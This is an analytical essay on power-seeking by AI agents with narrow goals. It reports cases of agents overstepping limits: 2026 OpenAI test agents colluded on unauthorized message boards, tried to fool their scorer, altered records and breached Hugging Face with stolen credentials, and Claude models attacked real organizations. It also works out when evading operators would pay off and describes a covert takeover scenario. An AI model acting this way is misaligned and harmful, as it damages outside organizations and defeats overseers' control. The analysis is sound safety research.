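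The relevant *T* depends on how far ahead the system plans, as well as on how long the job lasts. Suppose an agent has a 100-hour job but looks only 15 hours ahead. It expects 10 flaws from the detour and 15 from staying, so it stays. It makes the same comparison an hour later, and so never starts the detour that would have brought it 80 more flaws. Short jobs can have the opposite result. An agent that does a hundred 12-hour jobs, and aims to maximize the total number of flaws found, is planning over 1,200 hours. If it can keep the seized computers from one job to the next, the detour yields 2,380 flaws, compared with 1,200 from staying. Finding flaws is the only goal of both agents, so a developer who knew only that couldn't tell which of them would leave its scope.

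### Why AlphaZero stays on the board

No chess program has tried to acquire resources outside the game, however well it plays. A common reply to Omohundro is that lack of intelligence isn't the reason. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. A neural network guides its search through possible moves, and training adjusts the network to match the search results more closely. More training and computing power should bring AlphaZero closer to perfect chess. But every action in the search is a legal move and every consequence is a position on the board, so the search can't find a plan to acquire a second computer, however long it runs.

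*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes the argument in a general form. It mainly claims that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. On that view, a program by definition cannot step outside chess to win at chess. The post also objects that only designers have goals, not their programs, but sets this aside as a dispute about words.

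The post also accepts Omohundro's argument for a program whose possible actions extend beyond chess. It says that anyone who taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. The disagreement is then mostly about which systems people will build. Omohundro was describing a robot that understood the world and could act in it. AlphaZero has much the same goal but is a different kind of machine.

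AlphaZero is poor evidence for the fourth premise. Its final goal lies wholly within chess, but so does the chess robot's. AlphaZero doesn't gather resources outside chess because its only actions are chess moves and it has no information about anything else. A developer who relied on the narrow goal for safety, then connected the program to the internet and taught it about computers, would remove the limits that had actually confined it.

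### Three conditions

A system with a goal inside its domain will deliberately gather resources outside that domain only if it knows a way to do so, can carry it out, and has time to benefit. AlphaZero doesn't know of any such way and couldn't carry one out. A translation service with one sentence to translate has no time to benefit, even if it knows a lot about computers. Omohundro's robot meets all three conditions because he described it that way.

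To know of a route, the system needs general information and the ability to connect it with its own situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses this ability as "situational awareness". It includes knowing that one is a program running on physical hardware, what interface one is using, and how people will respond to one's actions. AlphaZero has learned human chess concepts such as king safety but nothing of this sort, while language models have learned some of it. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of the paper's questions about its own architecture and training. The paper distinguishes having such knowledge, which this tested, from using it unprompted when choosing what to do.

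An early version of GPT-4 sought a resource outside its task to help with the task. It needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot, and then told a human that it needed help because of a visual impairment. It gained only a few seconds of someone's eyesight.

Whether a system can take a route depends on its action space and the barriers around it. A system can only work on a barrier that its actions can reach. A trading system whose only tool places orders can't open a bank account, however well it places them, although a flaw in the tool's design might let it do more than that. Omohundro argued in his lecture that an intelligent system would treat any barrier between itself and its goal as one more problem to solve, which is too strong as a general claim.

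The hacking system is different because its skill is getting past barriers, and its job requires knowing how networks, passwords and rented servers work. Training it to do this narrow job better therefore also brings it closer to meeting the first two conditions. Its operators can still isolate it and keep its jobs short, but isolation is itself a software barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got through such a barrier during a hacking test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

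## How much power would a system with an in-domain goal seek?

A robot fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Ngo and colleagues borrow this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and point out that survival helps the robot only until the coffee arrives. Survival stays useful for much longer to a system with what they call a broadly scoped goal, which applies over long periods, on large scales or across many kinds of task. Both systems have a reason to avoid being switched off now, but the coffee robot has no reason to acquire a power station to keep itself running next year.

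An in-domain goal can be of either sort. A hacking system that has to check one server by noon is much like the coffee robot, whereas one that aims to find as many flaws as it can has no natural stopping point. Either may have a reason to take over a second server. But a second server isn't general power, so we also need to know when such a system would go on to take over millions.

### One detour after another

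The hacking agent described earlier has 100 hours, finds one flaw an hour, and can double its speed by spending ten hours seizing other computers. If it can repeat this detour and double its speed each time, then after k detours it has 100 − 10k hours left and finds 2^k flaws an hour, for a total of 2^k(100 − 10k). Alternatively, returns could diminish, so that successive detours multiply its speed by 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on.

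| Detours | Hours left for finding flaws | Flaws found if every detour doubles the speed | Flaws found if returns fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 80 | 320 | 240 |
| 3 | 70 | 560 | 262.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 960 | 253.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 5,120 | 94.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 5,120 | 47.5 |

With constant doubling, output peaks at 5,120 flaws after eight or nine detours, when the agent has spent 80 or 90 of its 100 hours acquiring computers. Anyone watching for the first three days would see it do nothing but take over computers, even though its only goal is to find flaws. With falling returns, it does best to stop after three detours and spend the other 70 hours finding flaws.

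The difference follows from the rule for a single detour. A detour that doubles the agent's speed is worthwhile only if more than 20 hours remain, so if every detour does this, the agent keeps taking them until it has almost run out of time. A fourth detour that adds only an eighth to its speed is worthwhile only if more than 90 hours remain, and the agent has 70. On the falling scale, a job of 1,000 hours would justify seven detours, or 7 percent of the agent's time, but no number of detours would make it five times as fast as it was at the start.

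Which pattern is more realistic depends on the skill and on what there is to take. An agent would probably capture the worst-protected machines first and find each later one harder, and extra machines would be of little use once the agent had searched all the code. But a system that used its first gains to become better at breaking in could get rising returns for a while. Constant doubling can't last, because over 1,000 hours it would call for 98 detours, and the world doesn't have enough computers for even half of them.

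Risk changes the figures less than one might expect. Suppose the operators have a 25 percent chance of catching each detour, and cancel everything the agent has found if they do. With constant doubling, the expected number of flaws now peaks at about 513, after seven or eight detours. An agent that maximized this number would make at least seven detours, despite having only a 13 percent chance of getting through seven uncaught. With falling returns, it could do no better than a single detour, which would yield 135 flaws on average.

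### From useful to catastrophic

A system may therefore want a few more computers or a great many, and arguments about instrumental convergence often don't distinguish between the two. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about things such as money and power:

- **Goal Realization:** having them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
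- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that warnings about AI systems seizing control depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while the usual arguments for instrumental convergence support a much weaker claim. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may also give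 some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Goal Realization holds for the hacking agent because more computers would help it find flaws. Goal Pursuit also holds if the job is long enough. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would hold only if the returns from adding computers stayed high far beyond any company's network, and an agent whose returns fall stops long before that. Goal Pursuit could still give a system considerable general power without bringing it close to controlling humanity. For example, a system that controlled ten thousand servers could do many things despite opposition.

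The bank example is less reassuring for a narrow system than for a person. Thorstad has scruples because he has several final goals. A system whose only final goal lies within hacking cannot have fairness or the rule of law as final goals, because both lie outside its domain. Only small benefits or large drawbacks would stop it from robbing the bank.

Real agents may not be like that, since many are language models that have learned much about human morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize the objection, but it had no progress on a task to give up by refusing, so its answer is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave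 many hours into a task. Ngo and colleagues add that a capable model may understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal, because training shapes its goals and favours whatever scores well. They also mention an experiment with text-based social games in which models fine-tuned to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

### A theorem about most goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent with a given goal would do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what would be best for agents with *most* goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts future rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. The agent cares about little beyond its next step when γ is close to 0, but as γ approaches 1 it comes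 to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. It always follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes its total discounted reward.

In the paper's main example, the agent stands at a junction with three exits. The left exit leads to a room with two spots, but the agent can stay put in only one of them. The right exit leads to a similar room where it can stay in either spot. The third exit leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave.

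Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the greatest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw every state's reward at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

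These figures depend on how we draw the rewards, and some reward functions make shutdown the best state. The proof therefore compares each reward function with its permutations, the versions that assign the same rewards to different states. Everything the agent can do in the left-hand room has a counterpart in the right-hand room. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. So among the permutations of any reward function, those that favor going left can never outnumber those that favor going right. Those that favor going right can be the majority, because the right-hand room has an extra state where the agent can stay.

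A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only where it ends up affects the average. In the example, it can settle permanently in any of four states, and only one is shutdown, so under most reward functions it does best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. If a ghost is waiting on the left, going left leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of final situations within reach. Under most reward functions, the agent should therefore avoid the ghost.

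From this they concluded that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledged that real policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. They noted, too, that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes a later theorem, from 2022, that extends the result to slightly suboptimal policies.

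### Dreamland

Thorstad objects first that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent can want more power in the theorem's sense, meaning a better position from which to achieve its goals, in order to save whales or drink green tea.

He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If agents really would go in, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see the different ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what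 it will do. That would weaken the argument about shutdown, which also relied on counting states.

His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. How a trained system behaves depends on how training shapes its values, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

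This criticism seems right if the theorem is treated as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about the hacking agent. We stipulated that agent's goal, so we can work out directly that captured computers help it and sheep don't. Thorstad's doubts about what most possible goals would favour therefore don't change our calculation of whether a detour would help the agent. They do mean that we can't use the theorem to estimate how much power it would seek.

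### A bias, and a ranking with gaps

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen goals push an agent towards power less strongly than Bostrom suggested. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random to represent our ignorance of them. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, small biases can appear. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each option are 38, 33 and 29 percent rather than equal.

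Gallow found three such biases in an agent's choices: towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found no bias towards gathering resources or improving technology. The biases he did find can conflict, because a step that opens up more choices may make the future less predictable. When a reader raised such a case, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

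Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth easily. Gallow thinks this assumes too much, since what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, and we are supposed to know nothing about what Sia wants. We know more about what an agent with an in-domain goal wants. While the hacking agent is seizing computers, it misses flaws it could have found, and a more capable agent would miss fewer if it could seize the same computers in less time.

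Tarsney argues that there is more truth in the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly would, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

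Most real choices aren't like this, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions. With ten possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
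- In the *boost* position, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3 in 12, and each of the others has a probability of 1 in 12.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the veto, because it guarantees a good result, while the boost gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one of the ten outcomes prefers the boost, because it gives a 25 percent chance of that outcome, compared with 11 percent under the veto. No single ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices, so we have to know something about an agent's goal to predict which position it will prefer.

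The gaps in the ranking matter less near the top. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent Tarsney considers, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He makes an exception for agents that can already expect a very good result without it and cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. He thinks instrumental convergence might do relatively little to help us predict what agents will do in a world of many strong competitors. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise assumes that a rational attempt at takeover requires a realistic chance of success.

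An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without leaving anyone else with less. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so obliging that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the toppings. A hacking agent that rents computers from a company with plenty to spare is in a similar position, but one that seizes computers has to stop their owners from taking them back.

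### Deadlines, quotas and penalties

Because the power a system seeks depends so much on its goal, designers might hope to limit power-seeking by limiting what the system pursues. The simplest way is to set a deadline. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so developing new technology or hoarding resources would just delay it. The theorem of Turner and colleagues leads to the same conclusion in the extreme case. When γ is 0 and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, their agent considers only its next state and is as likely to go left as right.

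But a deadline limits how long the agent works, not how fast it works. If our hacking agent could double its speed every ten minutes, a six-hour job would leave time for 34 doublings, making it 17 billion times as fast. No network could supply that many computers, so diminishing returns would stop the doubling long before the deadline. A deadline also limits the system only if it is part of the goal the system actually pursues. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions, because a network can represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

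A capped target, or quota, removes the reward for finding flaws beyond the cap. The standard reply is that the agent can never be certain of reaching its quota, so more resources will always raise the probability a little. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and raising its probability is one candidate. On that account, a second server promotes almost any quota, but we can still ask how much it raises the probability.

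Suppose the agent finds flaws at random moments, at an average rate of one an hour for 100 hours. A ten-hour detour that doubles its speed would raise the expected number of flaws from 100 to 180 and make the agent practically certain to meet any quota up to 100. The detour can therefore raise its chance of meeting the quota by no more than the chance that it would have missed the quota by staying in scope.

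| Quota | Chance of missing it without the detour |
|---|---|
| 50 flaws | about 1 in 85 million |
| 75 flaws | about 1 in 250 |
| 90 flaws | about 1 in 7 |
| 100 flaws | about 1 in 2 |

So the reply is correct, but the effect is tiny when success is already almost certain. If the detour had no drawbacks and the agent cared about nothing else, a gain of 1 in 85 million would be enough reason to take it. But the detour is no longer worthwhile once the risk of getting caught and losing everything exceeds the figure in the table. An agent with no quota would accept a risk of up to 44 percent for the same detour.

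Those odds hold only if the agent knows how fast it works. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to this network being so well built that it will find only 40 flaws in the time. The detour then improves its chance of reaching 50 by almost one in a thousand, tens of thousands of times the earlier improvement. That is still a weak reason to take a risk. In Tarsney's terms, a quota makes an agent easy to please, so it seeks power mainly to guard against the few outcomes in which it would fail. A quota close to the most the agent can manage, as ambitious targets usually are, does much less to limit power-seeking than a modest one.

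A penalty for side effects would lower the agent's score for changes it makes outside its job, such as taking over someone's computer. With falling returns, a penalty of more than 80 flaws per detour would keep the hacking agent from taking any. With constant doubling, eight detours bring it 5,020 extra flaws, so the penalty would have to exceed 627 per detour. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much the agent could gain. If its opportunities are better than they imagined, it will take detours despite the penalty.

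Constraints on side effects also have to cover them without leaving a gap. Ngo and colleagues discuss the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system that pursues a goal strongly enough will exploit even small loopholes in its constraints. For example, a system might learn both to make as much money as possible and to be honest. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of its money-making strategies will probably be honest by its definition but not by ours. Ngo and colleagues also warn that punishing the misbehaviour people notice can teach a system to misbehave in ways people don't notice.

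An agent that cared about side effects for their own sake would have a goal outside its domain. If the penalty is only a deduction from its score, the agent can avoid it either by leaving other people's computers alone or by taking them over and keeping the takeovers out of its operators' records.

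## What have hacking agents with narrow tasks done?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. Each agent had a narrow, scored task, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. They wrote down their reasoning as they worked, so we can compare their actions with the goals they seem to have had.

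The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They studied the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Their claims about what an agent believed or wanted are based mostly on that written reasoning.

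### Impossible tasks

The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, gave each agent a clear goal within its field. The agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method.

But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken with the specified flaw. They included these targets unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. In one task, the flaw affected only data that the program then threw away, so an agent couldn't use it to reveal the flag.

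An agent with an impossible task is like the hacking agent with a quota, except that it can't meet the quota by staying in scope. It therefore loses nothing by going out of scope, apart from any penalty. OpenAI had also given some agents enough budget to run for days. An achievable target and a short deadline would normally discourage an agent from going out of scope, but these agents had neither.

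OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95 percent of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off that model's filters against hacking for the test. All of the agents fetched software packages from the same internal store, where some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted in the store, and by the end of July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

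Within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task in the benchmark. The agents could have submitted these flags for perfect scores, but they held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, by replacing the target software with an easier version, interfering with the grading, or altering the records of their own actions.

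So a mistaken belief about the scorer greatly affected how many resources the agents gathered. Their goal stayed the same, and they could have reached it on the first night if they had understood the scorer correctly.

### What the agents took

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier runs of the test, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own code there.

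Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent took part, though some may have joined only briefly. Later arrivals brought the total to about 700.

These figures describe agents that were already cooperating to cheat. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly across the tasks, several thousand must have had an impossible task, and most of those never joined the board. Some may have cheated alone, since the investigators examined only agents that used the board. The 90 percent figure measures how readily an agent joined an attack that others had begun, not how likely an agent with an impossible task was to start one.

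| What the agents gained | What they used it for, or hoped to |
|---|---|
| Access to the open internet | Online research and contact with outside services |
| Control of a computing environment that another organization had rented from a cloud provider | More convenient internet access and a base for the attack |
| Hugging Face credentials | Getting at private datasets that might contain earlier runs |
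| The ability to run code on Hugging Face servers, and some private records and code | Looking for the scorer's code, for solutions, and for a link to the machines running the test |
| Administrator rights over OpenAI's package store | Unknown |

Almost everything in the left-hand column would be useful for many purposes, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Agents had also gone after some of it before. On June 26, agents in earlier runs gained administrator rights over the package store and used the store to leave messages for one another. OpenAI erased those messages and moved to a fresh copy of the store before the July tests, but within days the new agents had a message board again, and by July 13 they had administrator rights as well. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise unauthorized message boards since at least May.

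The agents had therefore used their skill and kept what it gained them, but they put it toward passing a hacking test, much as the trading system might rent computers only to trade faster. It is less clear how much general power this gave them. They were inside Hugging Face's servers for a couple of days, which is a serious breach, but they couldn't keep their access once people opposed them. Hugging Face cut it off on July 13, and the agents had no effective response.

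### Answers or the scorer?

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. On July 30, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that a model had hacked Hugging Face to try to get the solutions to its own test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They used AI tools to label the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

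| Motive that the labels record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools assigned each agent one primary motive. For about 60 percent, it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for roughly 30 percent, it was to find solutions or records of other runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent might look for a record of an earlier run to get the answer or to learn about grading. The earlier account therefore describes a motive that many agents probably had, but it leaves out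 the more common one.

Both motives concern the test score, so neither is a goal outside the agent's field. An agent that wants one answer can stop once it has it, but a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the board with every task, so it was worth a much larger shared effort.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials more generally, and the 44 that were exploring, are harder to interpret. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier runs might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". This could mean that the agent wanted access for its own sake. It could also mean that the agent was stuck on an impossible task and was collecting things that might turn out to be useful, as a person stuck on a problem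 does.

### Losing interest

If the agents had valued control of Hugging Face for its own sake, they should have tried to keep it whether or not it helped with the test. Activity fell sharply on July 12, partly because nothing the agents found had helped them trick the scorer, and partly because a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, at around 01:30 that morning. The investigators think some external process stopped these agents, which included all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Losing the coordinators would have made the group less active even if the remaining agents had wanted to keep control.

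The behaviour of one agent, which had been coordinating much of the work on the scorer, is more informative. It assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the machines running the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Even this is uncertain, because its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

The agents still running on July 13 reacted mildly to losing access. One noted that a credential had become invalid and told the others. Another mistook the lockout for a service fault and decided to wait. That day the group went back to hacking OpenAI's package store. This fits agents that wanted access as a means and moved on when it stopped being useful, but a few reactions after most of the attackers had gone are weak evidence.

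The transcripts also provide evidence about whether scruples restrain an agent partway through a task. The agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and carried on. One reasoned that outside systems weren't part of its assignment, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike these agents, GPT-4o had no work to lose when it gave good moral reasons in answer to Thorstad's question about an imaginary crime.

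A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another continued its attack but avoided shutting down or deleting the company's machines. A third considered e-mailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the third agent complied. So some agents gave weight to things outside the test, but not enough to stop most of what they were doing. The investigators found that between three and six agents thought about alerting a human, but they found none that tried to do so.

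### Helping the others

Some agents put their own scores at risk, which is the best evidence that they wanted something wider than those scores. The group wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent was no longer running. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer arrived. A faulty program might make the agent fail, and the agent could learn nothing from its report. Other agents agreed to crash their own target software to see what would replace it, although they would almost certainly fail if nothing did.

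An agent that counts only its own score should never give up a real chance of passing to help others, but one that counts everybody's score equally would give up a certain pass if this raised the chances of each of 700 others by more than about 0.15 percentage points. Some of the recruiting followed the second kind of reasoning. One agent urged a reluctant volunteer to go ahead, arguing that the information would save hundreds.

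Most of the sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Agents that had seen their own calculated flag thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. Recruiters also looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated and then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own a few minutes before submitting, because it thought what the others would learn did not justify the risk to its task.

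Wijk and colleagues mention several possible reasons why agents with nothing to lose might have helped each other instead of being indifferent. Agents wrote of wanting to help their peers, and one called its own contribution altruistic. They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. A few made explicit trades. Reciprocity probably played some part in the rest of the helping, but the investigators didn't notice the free-riding one would expect from agents that cared only about themselves.

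If we take the altruism at face value, the agents wanted all their peers to pass, which is a goal wider than their own tasks. Whether that goal was outside their field depends on what they wanted for their peers, and on this evidence it was mostly better scores on hacking tasks, which is still success within the field. A shared goal matters because, in a changing population, it doesn't end when one agent's run does. Several agents passed on their notes before their budgets ran out. The first agent on the board handed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Together they could pursue projects too long or too dangerous for any one of them.

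A few remarks go beyond this. One agent thought general-purpose capabilities might be useful to its community, and another was willing to build a tool partly for its "intellectual value". Such remarks would count as outside aims if they described stable final goals, but they could be passing thoughts, and nobody has tested which they are.

### What the investigators could not test

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Nobody could have read them all, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that this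 may have made the analysis too charitable about the attackers' reasoning, or made their teamwork look more impressive than it was. They found no case of an analysis agent lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

Coverage was better, as the investigators found the authors of 99 out of 100 randomly sampled messages among their transcripts. But they couldn't run the internal model, so they couldn't change an agent's situation and watch what it did. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, as well as anything that happened after July 13. OpenAI has reported that agents continued to compromise its systems after that date.

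This limits what we can conclude about final goals. An agent whose only goal is to pass and an agent that has access as a goal in itself will both break into a server that might help them pass. To tell them apart, someone would have to give an agent an easy way to pass and see whether it still tried to break into the server.

### Cotra's warning and the persistence view

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her own opinion in a separate essay. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the publicly known reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, given the number of agents, how well they cooperated and the ambition of their projects. In the earlier hacks, single agents got high scores in ways the designers hadn't intended, such as editing the tests they had to pass. In her takeover scenario, a later group of agents keeps a hidden presence inside an AI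 company, brings newer models into it, and gradually gains control as the company hands over more of its work. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

The other view is that the agents were simply persistent. They had a task they couldn't do, so they tried to get it done through communication, stolen access and deception. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". The phrase fits this view, since it brings to mind a spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have chosen.

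Cotra accepts that the agents were focused on an automated scorer, weren't trying very hard to hide from people and weren't pursuing a long-term plan. But she extrapolates from what they managed to do together, while the persistence view is based on what they were trying to achieve. The persistence view seems closer to the truth about motive. Nearly all the agents in the busiest hour were interested in the scorer, and no transcript that the investigators describe shows a plan for Hugging Face unrelated to the tests.

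Cotra's worry may still be well placed. An agent that persists at a long enough task has a reason to want a secure base that nobody can switch off, even if its goal lies within its field. Her forecast requires agents to become more capable, plan further ahead and perhaps care about a larger group, but they could still care about scores. The forecast's weak point is how much agents would still have to improve. The July agents failed to fool a scorer that wasn't checking, and agents maintaining a hidden presence would have to evade people who were looking for them. Her wording makes clear that "more than half" is an impression, and no measurement supports it.

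If the persistence view is right, the behaviour should mostly disappear when testers remove the impossible tasks. A British test in the same month provides a partial check.

### Did the models think the targets were real?

Before that, the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs examined, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations.

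In each run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, the internet was available. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to break out of anything to reach it. A model that mistook a real server for part of the simulation would have been acting within its domain as it understood it, so the breaches show a willingness to leave the domain only if the model knew the server was real. The three models involved differed in whether they knew this.

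The oldest model, Opus 4.7, was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued anyway. Anthropic's general explanation is that the model assumed the real company must be part of the exercise, but Anthropic reports that the model stated this assumption in only two of the four runs.

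Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. Early on, the model had reasoned correctly that the upload would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026, and never reconsidered.

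The model's upload of the package is a small example of how a narrow task can create a need for money. It needed an account with the registry, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways to get money to pay for one. These all failed, and it found an e-mail provider that didn't require a number. The model had no evident use for money beyond this purchase, and it stopped trying to get any once it had found that provider.

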